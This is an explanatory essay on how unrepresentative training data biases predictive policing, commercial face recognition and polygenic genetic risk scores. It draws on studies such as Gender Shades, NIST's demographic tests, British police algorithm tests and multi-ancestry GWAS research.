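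The direction of PredPol's bias depended on the data. Its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but in most settings they drifted towards white ones when it used records of all crimes, the reverse of the Oakland result. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and gave every crime the same 40 percent chance of being reported, wherever it happened. That assumption rules out the kind of error that appeared in Bogotá, so the simulation compares the methods under even reporting, although reporting in Baltimore may well be uneven.

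Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018, according to Semsar and colleagues, who write in 2026 as though the police still use them. They say the city did not test the tools for long-term effects beforehand. Information about the rest of the country is incomplete. Isaac cites a 2016 survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had adopted a predictive system or were exploring one. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. PredPol's maker, later renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a larger vendor, took over parts of its business. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned software that predicts whether a person will offend based only on a profile of that person, but not software that predicts where crime will happen.

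No federal register lists which American police departments use crime prediction in 2026, so nobody can say with confidence how many do. Outsiders can seldom test the products either. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal, Lum and Isaac write that many vendors treat their algorithms as proprietary, and that they could do the Oakland study only because researchers linked to PredPol had published their algorithm.

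## Face recognition and the photographs it was built on

Outsiders can sometimes obtain the police records used to train crime-prediction software, but its makers rarely let anyone test it. Errors in face recognition, by contrast, are well measured, because government laboratories in the United States and Britain have run commercial algorithms on large sets of photographs and published error rates for each demographic group. But most companies do not disclose the photographs they trained on, so researchers have to infer how much the errors result from faces missing from the training data.

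### Why early datasets were full of famous people

A model that recognises faces has to learn what stays the same about a person when the light, angle and haircut change. Its training data must therefore contain several photographs of each person, labelled to show which belong together. Recruiting and photographing thousands of volunteers was slow and expensive. News photographs were already online, they showed the same people repeatedly, and their captions gave the names.

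Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used such photographs for Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007. It holds 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, and 530 of the pictures show George W. Bush. Later collections were larger but relied on similar sources. CASIA-WebFace (2014) contains photographs of actors from the film site IMDb, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M (2016) contains about ten million web images of some 100,000 people, most of them public figures.

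In Ọnụọha's terms, this gap came mainly from cost. A dataset of famous people reflects the choices of the voters, film studios and newspapers that made them famous, so past inequality in public life became representation bias in the data without anyone having to intend it. In 2014 the computer scientists Hu Han and Anil Jain estimated that Labeled Faces in the Wild was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white.

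Labeled Faces in the Wild was also the leading benchmark. In 2014, Facebook announced that its DeepFace system matched faces in the collection with 97.35 percent accuracy, close to human performance. Such an average hides errors on a small group, so developers could not tell from a high score whether a system performed poorly on darker-skinned women.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed the problem in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial programs that classify the face in a photograph as male or female, which is a different task from identifying the person. They grouped people by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, because racial categories vary from country to country.

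Buolamwini and Gebru began with two existing benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of public figures, and 86.2 percent of Adience, a set of photographs from Flickr. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4 percent of IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They also used labelled photographs of public figures, but they chose the parliaments for balance. Women made up 44.6 percent of the new set and darker-skinned people 46.4 percent.

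The table gives the percentage of faces that each company's product misclassified in 2017. The last column comes from a retest in August 2018, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
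| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3 percent, but its product misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, was slightly more accurate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men, so skin colour alone cannot explain its errors with darker-skinned women.

All three companies improved within about a year. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original study had left out, and found that Amazon misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 percent. Publicity seems to have mattered, since the rest of the industry had not solved the problem in the meantime. The effect of better data is harder to judge, because Microsoft said in 2018 that it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier itself.

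### How a face search works

*Gender Shades* soon became standard evidence against face recognition, which it had not tested. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected to this use of the paper and set out to measure the equivalent errors in recognition.

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and compares two vectors to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. Unlike a sex classifier, which chooses between categories that its developers fixed in advance, a recognition algorithm has no category for any particular person, and its training data usually didn't include the people whose photographs it compares.

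In one-to-one matching, the system compares a new photograph with a single stored one, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In one-to-many matching, it compares a photograph of an unknown person, the probe, with everyone in a database, the gallery. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, reduces false positives but causes more false negatives. The system normally applies one threshold to everybody. If an algorithm tends to give pairs of West African women higher similarity scores than pairs of Polish men, the shared threshold will produce more false positives among the women.

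Searching a large gallery magnifies a small error rate. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different people with probability f. If the person in the probe is not in a gallery of N people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N f

The approximation holds when N f is small, and the formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not true of every algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and women and men never match each other. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery has about a 20 percent chance of a false match, compared with 0.8 percent for a man who is not in the gallery. A thousand such searches for each sex would produce about 200 false matches among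 women and 8 among men, although women are a fifth of the gallery.

False positives and false negatives also harm different people. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them, a false negative, can try again. In a police search, as Patrick Grother said in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, a false positive "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates that warrant further scrutiny." This harms someone whose photograph was in the searched database and who may have had nothing to do with the crime.

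Some police systems use no threshold and return a fixed number of faces, perhaps fifty, for every search. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every face returned is wrong, whatever the person's race, and avoiding a false match depends on the officer who reviews them. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) rated algorithms as far superior to humans at this task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026 that followed a face recognition error. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not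 pregnant.

### NIST's tests

For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American visa and immigration applications, border crossings and mugshots. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

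In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one tests. Poor photography can't explain these results, since they appeared in well-lit portraits. Poor photography did seem to affect false negatives, which were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean in the hurried pictures taken at the border.

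Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of the pattern, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white ones. NIST did not know what data any company had trained on, so Grother and colleagues treated the developer's location as a proxy for the racial mix of its training data. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues had found a similar effect in a 2011 study, which combined algorithms from Western countries into one system and algorithms from East Asian countries into another. Each system did relatively better on faces from its own region.

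This evidence is indirect but quite strong for East Asian faces. If those faces were inherently harder for a computer to tell apart, Chinese algorithms should have done poorly on them too. But Chinese developers may also have tested and tuned their products on local faces, which would have a similar effect to training on them. The finding is less informative about African faces, for which Grother and colleagues reported no such reversal. They did not try to explain what caused any of their results.

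NIST's December 2025 leaderboard notes attribute uneven false positive rates to developers training their algorithms on insufficiently diverse data and not training them to equalise those rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says only that under-representation in the training data can have this effect.

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019. In the June 2026 talk, Grother described placing a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms picked it as the best match for a later photograph of him in full profile. But the disparities remain. For one of the one-to-one algorithms in the talk, the false match rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 when both were from Poland and 1 in 1,550 when both were from Ghana. In one-to-many searches, Grother highlighted a false positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East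 European men. Part of that difference comes from the gallery, which in NIST's published set-up contains more than five times as many East Asian women as East European men. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's latest one-to-one results still showed disparities.

The disparity in false positives varies between products. In an example from the leaderboard notes, one algorithm's false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for East European women, while another's rates for the other groups were within three times its rate for East European women. By 2019, several developers, including the French company Idemia, had submitted search algorithms for which NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups. Large disparities are therefore avoidable, and a police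 force can choose an algorithm without them.

### The British police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, taken of people detained at police stations, and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). On 4 December 2025, the government published tests of the algorithm the police were using, made by the German company Cognitec.

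For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), scientists at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies. They mixed some of the pictures into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, the algorithm, run without a threshold, ranked the right person first 3,510 times, so it could evidently find people from every group.

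The scientists also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold. The hit rate is the share of searches that found a person who was in the gallery, and the other columns give false positive rates, all in percent.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
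| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. The difference is statistically reliable, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the false matches in that group came from a single volunteer. Black men had a rate of only 0.4 percent, so almost all the errors in the Black group involved women.

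A strict threshold removed the false positives but left disparities in missed matches, which help suspects but hurt victims. At 0.90, the algorithm found 97.9 percent of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3 percent of the white people and 86.9 percent of the Black people.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the threshold in use. But according to the Home Office summary, searches at that threshold find the right person over 99 percent of the time. In the laboratory's figures, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reach that rate, and at those thresholds false positives are clearly unequal. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the test gallery, which gives each search many more chances of a false match.

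Who gets wrongly listed depends on who is searched for as well as on the algorithm, because false matches mostly fall on people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe. When every group was searched equally often at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top wrong candidates. The figure fell to 9 percent when the scientists reweighted the searches to follow arrest numbers, since most people arrested are men. But arrests are also unequal. Black people are 4 percent of the population of England and Wales but nearly 10 percent of arrests in the groups the laboratory counted, and faces enter the gallery through arrests. If Black faces were indeed scarce in the training data, this is close to what Ọnụọha meant by "over-collected and under-represented".

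### What the police knew, and when

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and uneven performance across racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings and ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

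The number of searches that returned a result fell by three-quarters, and the complaint is worth considering because some of those results would have been correct. But in the laboratory test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8 percent of the true matches. Either most of the candidates that disappeared were wrong, or pictures from security cameras score far lower than the clear photographs used in the test. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many were the right person, which is needed to judge the trade-off. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

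The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the Home Office and police had not told the ICO despite regular contact.

The government had meanwhile bought a replacement from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that algorithm's tests says that it has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and produced no false positives in any group. This is much better than Cognitec's algorithm, which had to miss some true matches to avoid false positives. The result still applies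 only to those thresholds and that kind of photograph. ID Tech Wire reported that an earlier British test of NEC's algorithm also found no false positives at a strict setting, but that a racial imbalance returned when the testers lowered the threshold.

The Home Office planned to test the Idemia algorithm early in 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces had used the old one. That same year, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that police had arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software for searching stored photographs confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

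In 2026 Essex Police also paused its live cameras, which use a different system to check passers-by against a watchlist. University of Cambridge researchers had sent 188 actors past the cameras and found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist correctly. It made only six false identifications, but four were of Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. If errors were unrelated to race, at least four of the six would involve Black people about 4 percent of the time. Wilding and Booth mention excessive training on Black faces as one possible reason, which would be the opposite of a missing dataset. Essex Police has since revised its procedures and said it was confident enough to resume using the cameras.

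None of these British tests isolates training data as the cause. The testers ran finished products and had no access to the photographs used to train them. Idemia's algorithm may do better because of more varied training data, a better design, or a training method that penalised unequal errors.

### Is balanced data enough?

To separate these causes, researchers have to train models themselves and change only the mix of faces. Mei Wang and Weihong Deng came close to this in *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained the same type of model on two collections of celebrity photographs. One roughly followed the racial make-up of the world's population, and the other contained 7,000 people from each of four groups: African, East Asian, South Asian and white. With the first collection, the model was correct on about 97 percent of pairs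 of white faces and 94 percent of pairs of African faces. With the balanced collection, the figures were about 96 and 94 percent. The gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at white faces. The balanced collection was also smaller, which may account for some of that decline.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues varied the racial mix of the training data more widely. A model trained only on African faces was less biased than one trained on equal numbers from each group. Vítor Albiero and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy for both.

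The risk formula in the first section helps explain this. Balancing a dataset equalises the groups' shares, π_g, but not their risks, R_g, because one group's photographs may be harder to match if they are darker or blurrier, or show more changes of hairstyle and make-up. Developers who want equal error rates may therefore need unequal numbers of photographs, or a loss function that directly penalises differences in error between groups. Model design also matters. In 2023 Samuel Dooley and colleagues searched many model designs while keeping the training data fixed, and found some that were both more accurate and less biased than the standard ones.

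These experiments use celebrity photographs and far less data than a large company has, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial products. But they show that the mix of training faces changes who a model fails on, and that an equal mix does not guarantee equal results.

### Where the extra faces came from

Companies that wanted more varied faces often used people's photographs without asking them. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of nearly a million Flickr photographs that it had annotated to help researchers reduce bias. In March NBC News reported that IBM had not told the photographers or the people pictured. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but those licences did not amount to consent from the people in the photographs. Microsoft withdrew its MS-Celeb-1M dataset the same year, after the artist and researcher Adam Harvey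 showed that its "celebrities" included journalists and activists, some of them critics of surveillance.

Paying people did not necessarily make the collection fair. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had offered $5 gift cards for face scans and had sought out people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. Some contractors said their managers had told them to describe the scan as a game and to hide that they were recording. Google said it wanted the face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work for all skin tones, and suspended the project. The aim was sound, and dark-skinned customers would have benefited. But the people who supplied the missing data were poor enough for $5 to matter, and some apparently did not know they were being recorded.

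In November 2025, Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI described the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature*, trying to show that a company could collect photographs of people properly. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. Participants described their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a face. When the researchers tested existing models on the photographs, some were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. They traced part of the difference to greater variety in hairstyles, which a benchmark that recorded only sex and skin colour would have missed.

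FHIBE is more useful for testing models than for training them. Sony intended it for evaluation, and it is about a thousandth the size of MS-Celeb-1M, so companies still need other sources of training photographs. Collecting millions of faces on the same terms would cost far more, and some people would still refuse. Consent gives participants some control afterwards, since Sony can remove their photographs from the dataset on request. Researchers kept sharing copies of MS-Celeb-1M long after Microsoft took it down.

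## Genetic risk scores and the people never sampled

IBM and Microsoft could collect faces without asking the people pictured, but a genetic study usually needs volunteers who give blood or saliva and share their medical history, so its training data depends on whom researchers invite and who agrees. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 72 percent of participants came from three countries, the United States, Britain and Iceland. Doctors are starting to use risk scores built on these volunteers' data, and the scores tend to work best for people of European ancestry and worst for people of African ancestry.

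### From DNA to a score

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and any two people share nearly all of them. A variant is a position where people differ. Everyone inherits one copy of most of their DNA from each parent, so a person can carry 0, 1 or 2 copies of a particular version of a variant.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches for variants linked to a trait, such as body mass index (BMI), which is weight adjusted for height. Researchers measure perhaps a million variants in each participant. For each one, they check whether people with more copies tend to have a higher BMI and estimate the average change per copy, written β. Most common diseases depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so a single variant predicts very little. A polygenic score adds them up:

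S = Σ β_j x_j

Here x_j is the number of copies of variant j that a person carries, and β_j is the variant's estimated effect. If someone has two copies of a variant whose β is 0.2 and one copy of a variant whose β is −0.1, those two variants add 0.3 to their score. The score is a simple machine-learning model, with data from the GWAS participants as its training data and the β values as its adjustable settings.

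Geneticists usually measure a score's accuracy by R², the share of the variation between people that the score explains. Even a good score for BMI leaves most of the variation unexplained, because diet, income and chance also affect BMI.

### Who takes part

People of European ancestry are about 16 percent of the world's population. As of mid-2025, they made up 90.53 percent of participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), according to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026).

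The imbalance has not shrunk steadily. The European share was about 80 percent in 2016. On the GWAS Diversity Monitor, a public tracker built by University of Oxford researchers, it was 89.31 percent in March 2020 and 94.48 percent in September 2024. Small changes in these figures mean little, since for 2023 alone Corpas and colleagues report 86.5 percent and *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports 95.2 percent.

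The tracker also counts a person again for every study that uses their data. In 2021 it showed 3,675.9 million participants in the United Kingdom, which has 67 million people. The European share therefore reflects how often researchers reuse European data as well as how many Europeans they have sampled. However, the share of studies that drew more than a tenth of their participants from non-European backgrounds rose from 23.2 percent before 2017 to 35.1 percent by the end of 2024, according to *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*. Both trends can be real, since researchers can run more diverse studies while reusing the big European datasets even faster. Africans remain very scarce by any count. In 2023, people labelled African made up 0.47 percent of participants, not counting African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans.

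### Why researchers keep using the same people

The UK Biobank, a store of genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers, includes roughly 425,000 people labelled White British. A team with a new question can apply for the data and start work without recruiting anybody. Building a comparable collection in a country that lacks one takes clinics, laboratories, trained staff and years of follow-up. This is the cost-benefit reason on Ọnụọha's list, and past choices reinforce it because each European study makes the next one easier. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* that the chips used to measure variants may favour those common in Europeans, and that other supporting resources are scarce for other populations.

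Past abuses have also made some people unwilling to volunteer. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, American government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient, without her consent, and laboratories around the world still use cells grown from them. Corpas and colleagues describe a lasting mistrust of research among marginalised groups.

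Researchers also leave out people who have already volunteered, which mistrust cannot explain. The UK Biobank holds data on about 35,000 people of non-European ancestry, and most analyses exclude them for a technical reason. If a variant is more common in one group, it will appear to be linked to anything else that differs between the groups, such as diet. Statisticians can adjust for this, but it is simpler to analyse one large group of people with similar ancestry. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*, written by the team that runs the main public register of these studies, also attributes part of the imbalance to researchers' choice of cohorts. Analysing those 35,000 people would cost far less than recruiting a new cohort, although they are too few to close the gap.

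### Markers that lose their meaning

A GWAS usually finds a marker, a variant near the one that affects the trait. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. Recombination breaks up the stretches over many generations, and the correlations that survive depend on a population's history. In *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026) explain that the small groups who left Africa carried only part of its genetic diversity. African populations have kept more of that diversity, and their correlations extend over shorter distances.

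If a marker has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant in the sampled population, it captures 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variation that the causal variant produces. If the correlation is 0.4 in another population, the marker captures only 16 percent there, even when the causal variant is equally common and has the same effect in both.

When a score has many markers, its weights are also wrong relative to one another outside the sampled population. Suppose two independent causal variants are equally important, and each has a marker whose correlation with it is 0.9 in the sampled population. In a second population, the correlations are 0.9 and 0.1. The original score weights the markers equally and captures 25 percent of the variation there, but with new weights it would capture 41 percent. A modest amount of data from the second population can therefore help even if it reveals no new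 variants, though it cannot restore the original 81 percent because one of the markers is nearly useless there.

### Variants that are common in only one place

The variation that a variant accounts for also depends on how common it is:

2p(1 − p)β²

Here p is the variant's frequency, the share of all copies in the population that carry it. The term 2p(1 − p) equals 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.095 when p is 0.05, so the same variant with the same effect accounts for less than a fifth as much variation at the lower frequency.

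This quantity also determines how easily a GWAS can detect a variant. A European study mostly finds variants that are common in Europeans, so the resulting score includes many that contribute little in other populations and omits many that matter in them. For example, *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* recounts that cholesterol-lowering variants that disable the gene PCSK9 have a combined frequency of 2 percent in African Americans and below 0.1 percent in European Americans. If these were a single variant, a study would need roughly twenty times as many European Americans as African Americans to detect it. Their discovery led to two cholesterol drugs, alirocumab and evolocumab, which doctors prescribe to patients of any ancestry.

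### Different environments

A β value is a variant's average effect among the people sampled, so it depends partly on how they live. A variant that increases appetite, for example, may raise weight a great deal where food is cheap but hardly at all where it is scarce. Martin and colleagues give the example of alcohol-use disorder, whose rates differ between populations partly because alcohol is easier to get in some places and partly because people differ genetically in how they metabolise it. By contrast, they report that the genetic basis of schizophrenia is nearly identical in East Asians and Europeans, with a correlation of 0.98.

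Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, put all these factors into one formula. In simplified form it is

R₂² / R₁² ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × L

The left side is the score's accuracy in a new population divided by its accuracy in the sampled one. On the right, ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations, h² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, and L combines the marker correlations and variant frequencies. Martin and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.75 between genetic effects on BMI in British and Japanese people. If ρ had that value, it alone would reduce accuracy to 56 percent of its level in the sampled population.

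To isolate L, Wang and colleagues simulated traits with the same causal variants, effects and heritability in every population. A score trained on Europeans kept about 91 percent of its accuracy in South Asians, 77 percent in East Asians and 46 percent in people of African ancestry. Large gaps can therefore arise even when the underlying biology is the same. Changing the size of the European training sample between 100,000 and 300,000 people altered accuracy by the same proportion in every group. If European accuracy doubled from 4 to 8 percent, accuracy in people of African ancestry would rise from about 1.8 to 3.7 percent, and the absolute gap would double.

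For real traits such as BMI and type 2 diabetes, the researchers attributed 70 to 80 percent of the loss in people of African ancestry to L. Environments, differences in effect and other factors account for the rest. Their method covers only scores built from the most strongly associated variants, so the split may differ for scores that include weaker ones.

### How much accuracy is lost

Martin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2019 by testing scores trained on European data for 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements, in the UK Biobank. Wang and colleagues cite the average losses in accuracy, compared with Europeans, as about 37 percent in South Asians, 50 percent in East Asians and 78 percent in people of African ancestry.

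Martin and colleagues also trained scores on British and Japanese samples of the same size. Each set of scores predicted better for the population it was trained on. Chinese face recognition algorithms similarly did well on East Asian faces, but in this study the researchers controlled the training data. Both sets of scores did badly for people of African ancestry.

Genetic risk scores trained on European data can be close to useless in Africa. In *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations*, Majara, Kalungi and colleagues (2023) used such scores to predict 32 traits in Uganda. The scores explained an average of 0.7 percent of the variation, and the best one, for platelet size, explained 3.6 percent. The PHG Foundation's *The polygenic score paradox* cites a BMI score that explained 17.6 percent of the variation in Europeans but 2.2 percent in rural Ugandans.

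Newer scores combine data from several populations. The method PRS-CSx estimates a separate set of weights for each population, based on that population's own marker correlations. It uses the large European study to help identify which variants are likely to matter in the smaller ones, then combines the resulting scores in the proportions that predict best in a separate group of people. Another method, BridgePRS, starts with the European weights and revises them as far as the data from the smaller study support.

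*A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* (2026) tested such a combination in All of Us, a large American health study. The table shows how many independent variants the researchers found in each ancestry group and how much of the variation in BMI the combined score explained.

| Ancestry group | Variants found | Variation explained (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| European | 5,875 | 9.88 |
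| Admixed American | 312 | 7.79 |
| South Asian | 79 | 7.23 |
| East Asian | 702 | 6.46 |
| African | 945 | 2.60 |

In every group, the combined score did at least as well as any score trained on a single ancestry. But it was 74 percent less accurate in people of African ancestry than in Europeans. That loss was not much smaller than the average loss in 2019, although the 2019 average covered 17 traits. The score worked nearly three times as well in South Asians as in the African group, even though the researchers found far fewer variants in South Asians, only 79. Much of what researchers learn from a GWAS of Europeans also applies to South Asians, who are genetically closer to Europeans, while accuracy in people of African ancestry depends much more on data from that group.

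Training a risk score only on people of the same ancestry as the patients doesn't solve the problem while those samples are small. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* found that, for this type of irregular heartbeat, scores trained on African or admixed American data alone did slightly or clearly worse than an older score trained on all ancestries together. Scores that combined the ancestry-matched data with the pooled data did better than the older score.

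Deep learning has not removed the gap either. A neural network can represent interactions between variants, which a simple sum cannot. One such network, DisPred, is designed to separate the genetic patterns that reflect ancestry from those that affect the trait. Another, PRS-Net, groups variants by gene and passes information between connected genes. In a July 2026 review, Oselu and colleagues say it is still an open question when such models beat good linear scores in a fair comparison. A flexible model can learn patterns of ancestry that happen to predict a trait in the training data and then fail elsewhere. There may also be little to gain, since Martin and colleagues note that effects beyond the simple sum explain little of the variation in most complex traits. A model that could identify causal variants from the DNA sequence itself would avoid the problem with markers, but variant frequencies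 and environments would still differ between populations.

### Ancestry is a matter of degree

Ancestry has no sharp boundaries, although labels such as "African" and "European" make these tables easier to read. A study that Pomales-Matos and colleagues describe measured each patient's genetic distance from the centre of the training data. Among African Americans, accuracy fell steadily with distance (a correlation of −0.88), and accuracy in the most distant tenth of patients was about a quarter of that in the patients closest to the training data. Majara and colleagues found that accuracy also differs between populations within Africa.

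Race is a social category that affects health partly through how other people treat someone. Genetic ancestry describes which populations a person's DNA resembles. The two overlap, but one is a poor guide to the other. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* (2026) analysed nearly 12,000 Latino participants in the United States, whose DNA combined European, Indigenous American and African ancestry in widely varying proportions. A score chosen by the ethnicity on a patient's form would suit some of these people and not others. In *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics*, Kaplan and Fullerton (2022) trace current disputes over the scores to an unresolved question about which of these differences matter for health, and why.

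Some newer methods drop the categories. DiscoDivas, for example, blends several scores according to a patient's genetic distance from the groups used to tune them. This is more accurate in principle, but it can't compensate when researchers have sampled almost nobody genetically similar to the patient.

### New cohorts, and the money for them

The Human Heredity and Health in Africa initiative, or H3Africa, was the largest attempt to sample the continent. By 2019 it had received more than $216 million from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, for research led by African scientists. It also trained people and built a computing network so they could analyse the data in Africa.

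All of Us has had the most direct effect on recent scores. Its June 2026 release covers more than 747,000 participants and includes over 535,000 complete genomes (NIH, 2026). NIH says that 86 percent of participants come from groups historically underrepresented in medical research, but it counts women, older adults and rural residents among them, so the figure is a poor measure of ancestral diversity. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) compares ancestry directly, reporting that All of Us supplied about three times as many people of non-European ancestry as other major datasets previously used for polygenic scores.

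The programme received $541 million in the 2023 fiscal year, but its funding has since fallen sharply, and NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million for 2027. Most of the decline comes from the end of a ten-year fund that Congress created in 2016. NIH says the cuts have reduced enrolment, limited data collection and delayed plans to recruit children. Other federal bodies contributed about $106 million for particular studies in 2026, but NIH says this does not fully replace the lost funding. Friends of All of Us (2026), a group that lobbies for the programme, warns that the regular budget would cover little beyond storing the data and samples safely. Researchers can keep using the genomes already collected, but the BMI results suggest that many more are needed from people of African ancestry.

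### Whether to use the scores now

Supporters of early use argue that a score can be calculated from birth, long before high blood pressure or cholesterol appears, so doctors could start screening or treatment sooner for the people at greatest risk. Harvard Medicine (2024) reports research by the cardiologist Pradeep Natarajan suggesting that one person in five has a genetic risk of coronary artery disease three times the average. In 2023, Natarajan and a colleague built a score that outperformed earlier ones in people of European, Hispanic, South Asian and African ancestry.

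The tools doctors already use aren't fair either. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a study of the equations that American doctors long used to estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke. For a third of Black adults, the estimate was below 70 percent or above 250 percent of the estimate for white adults with the same risk factors. Those patients would still get biased predictions if doctors refused to use polygenic scores. This argument is getting weaker, though, because a newer set of equations, PREVENT, leaves out race and has performed well in American tests.

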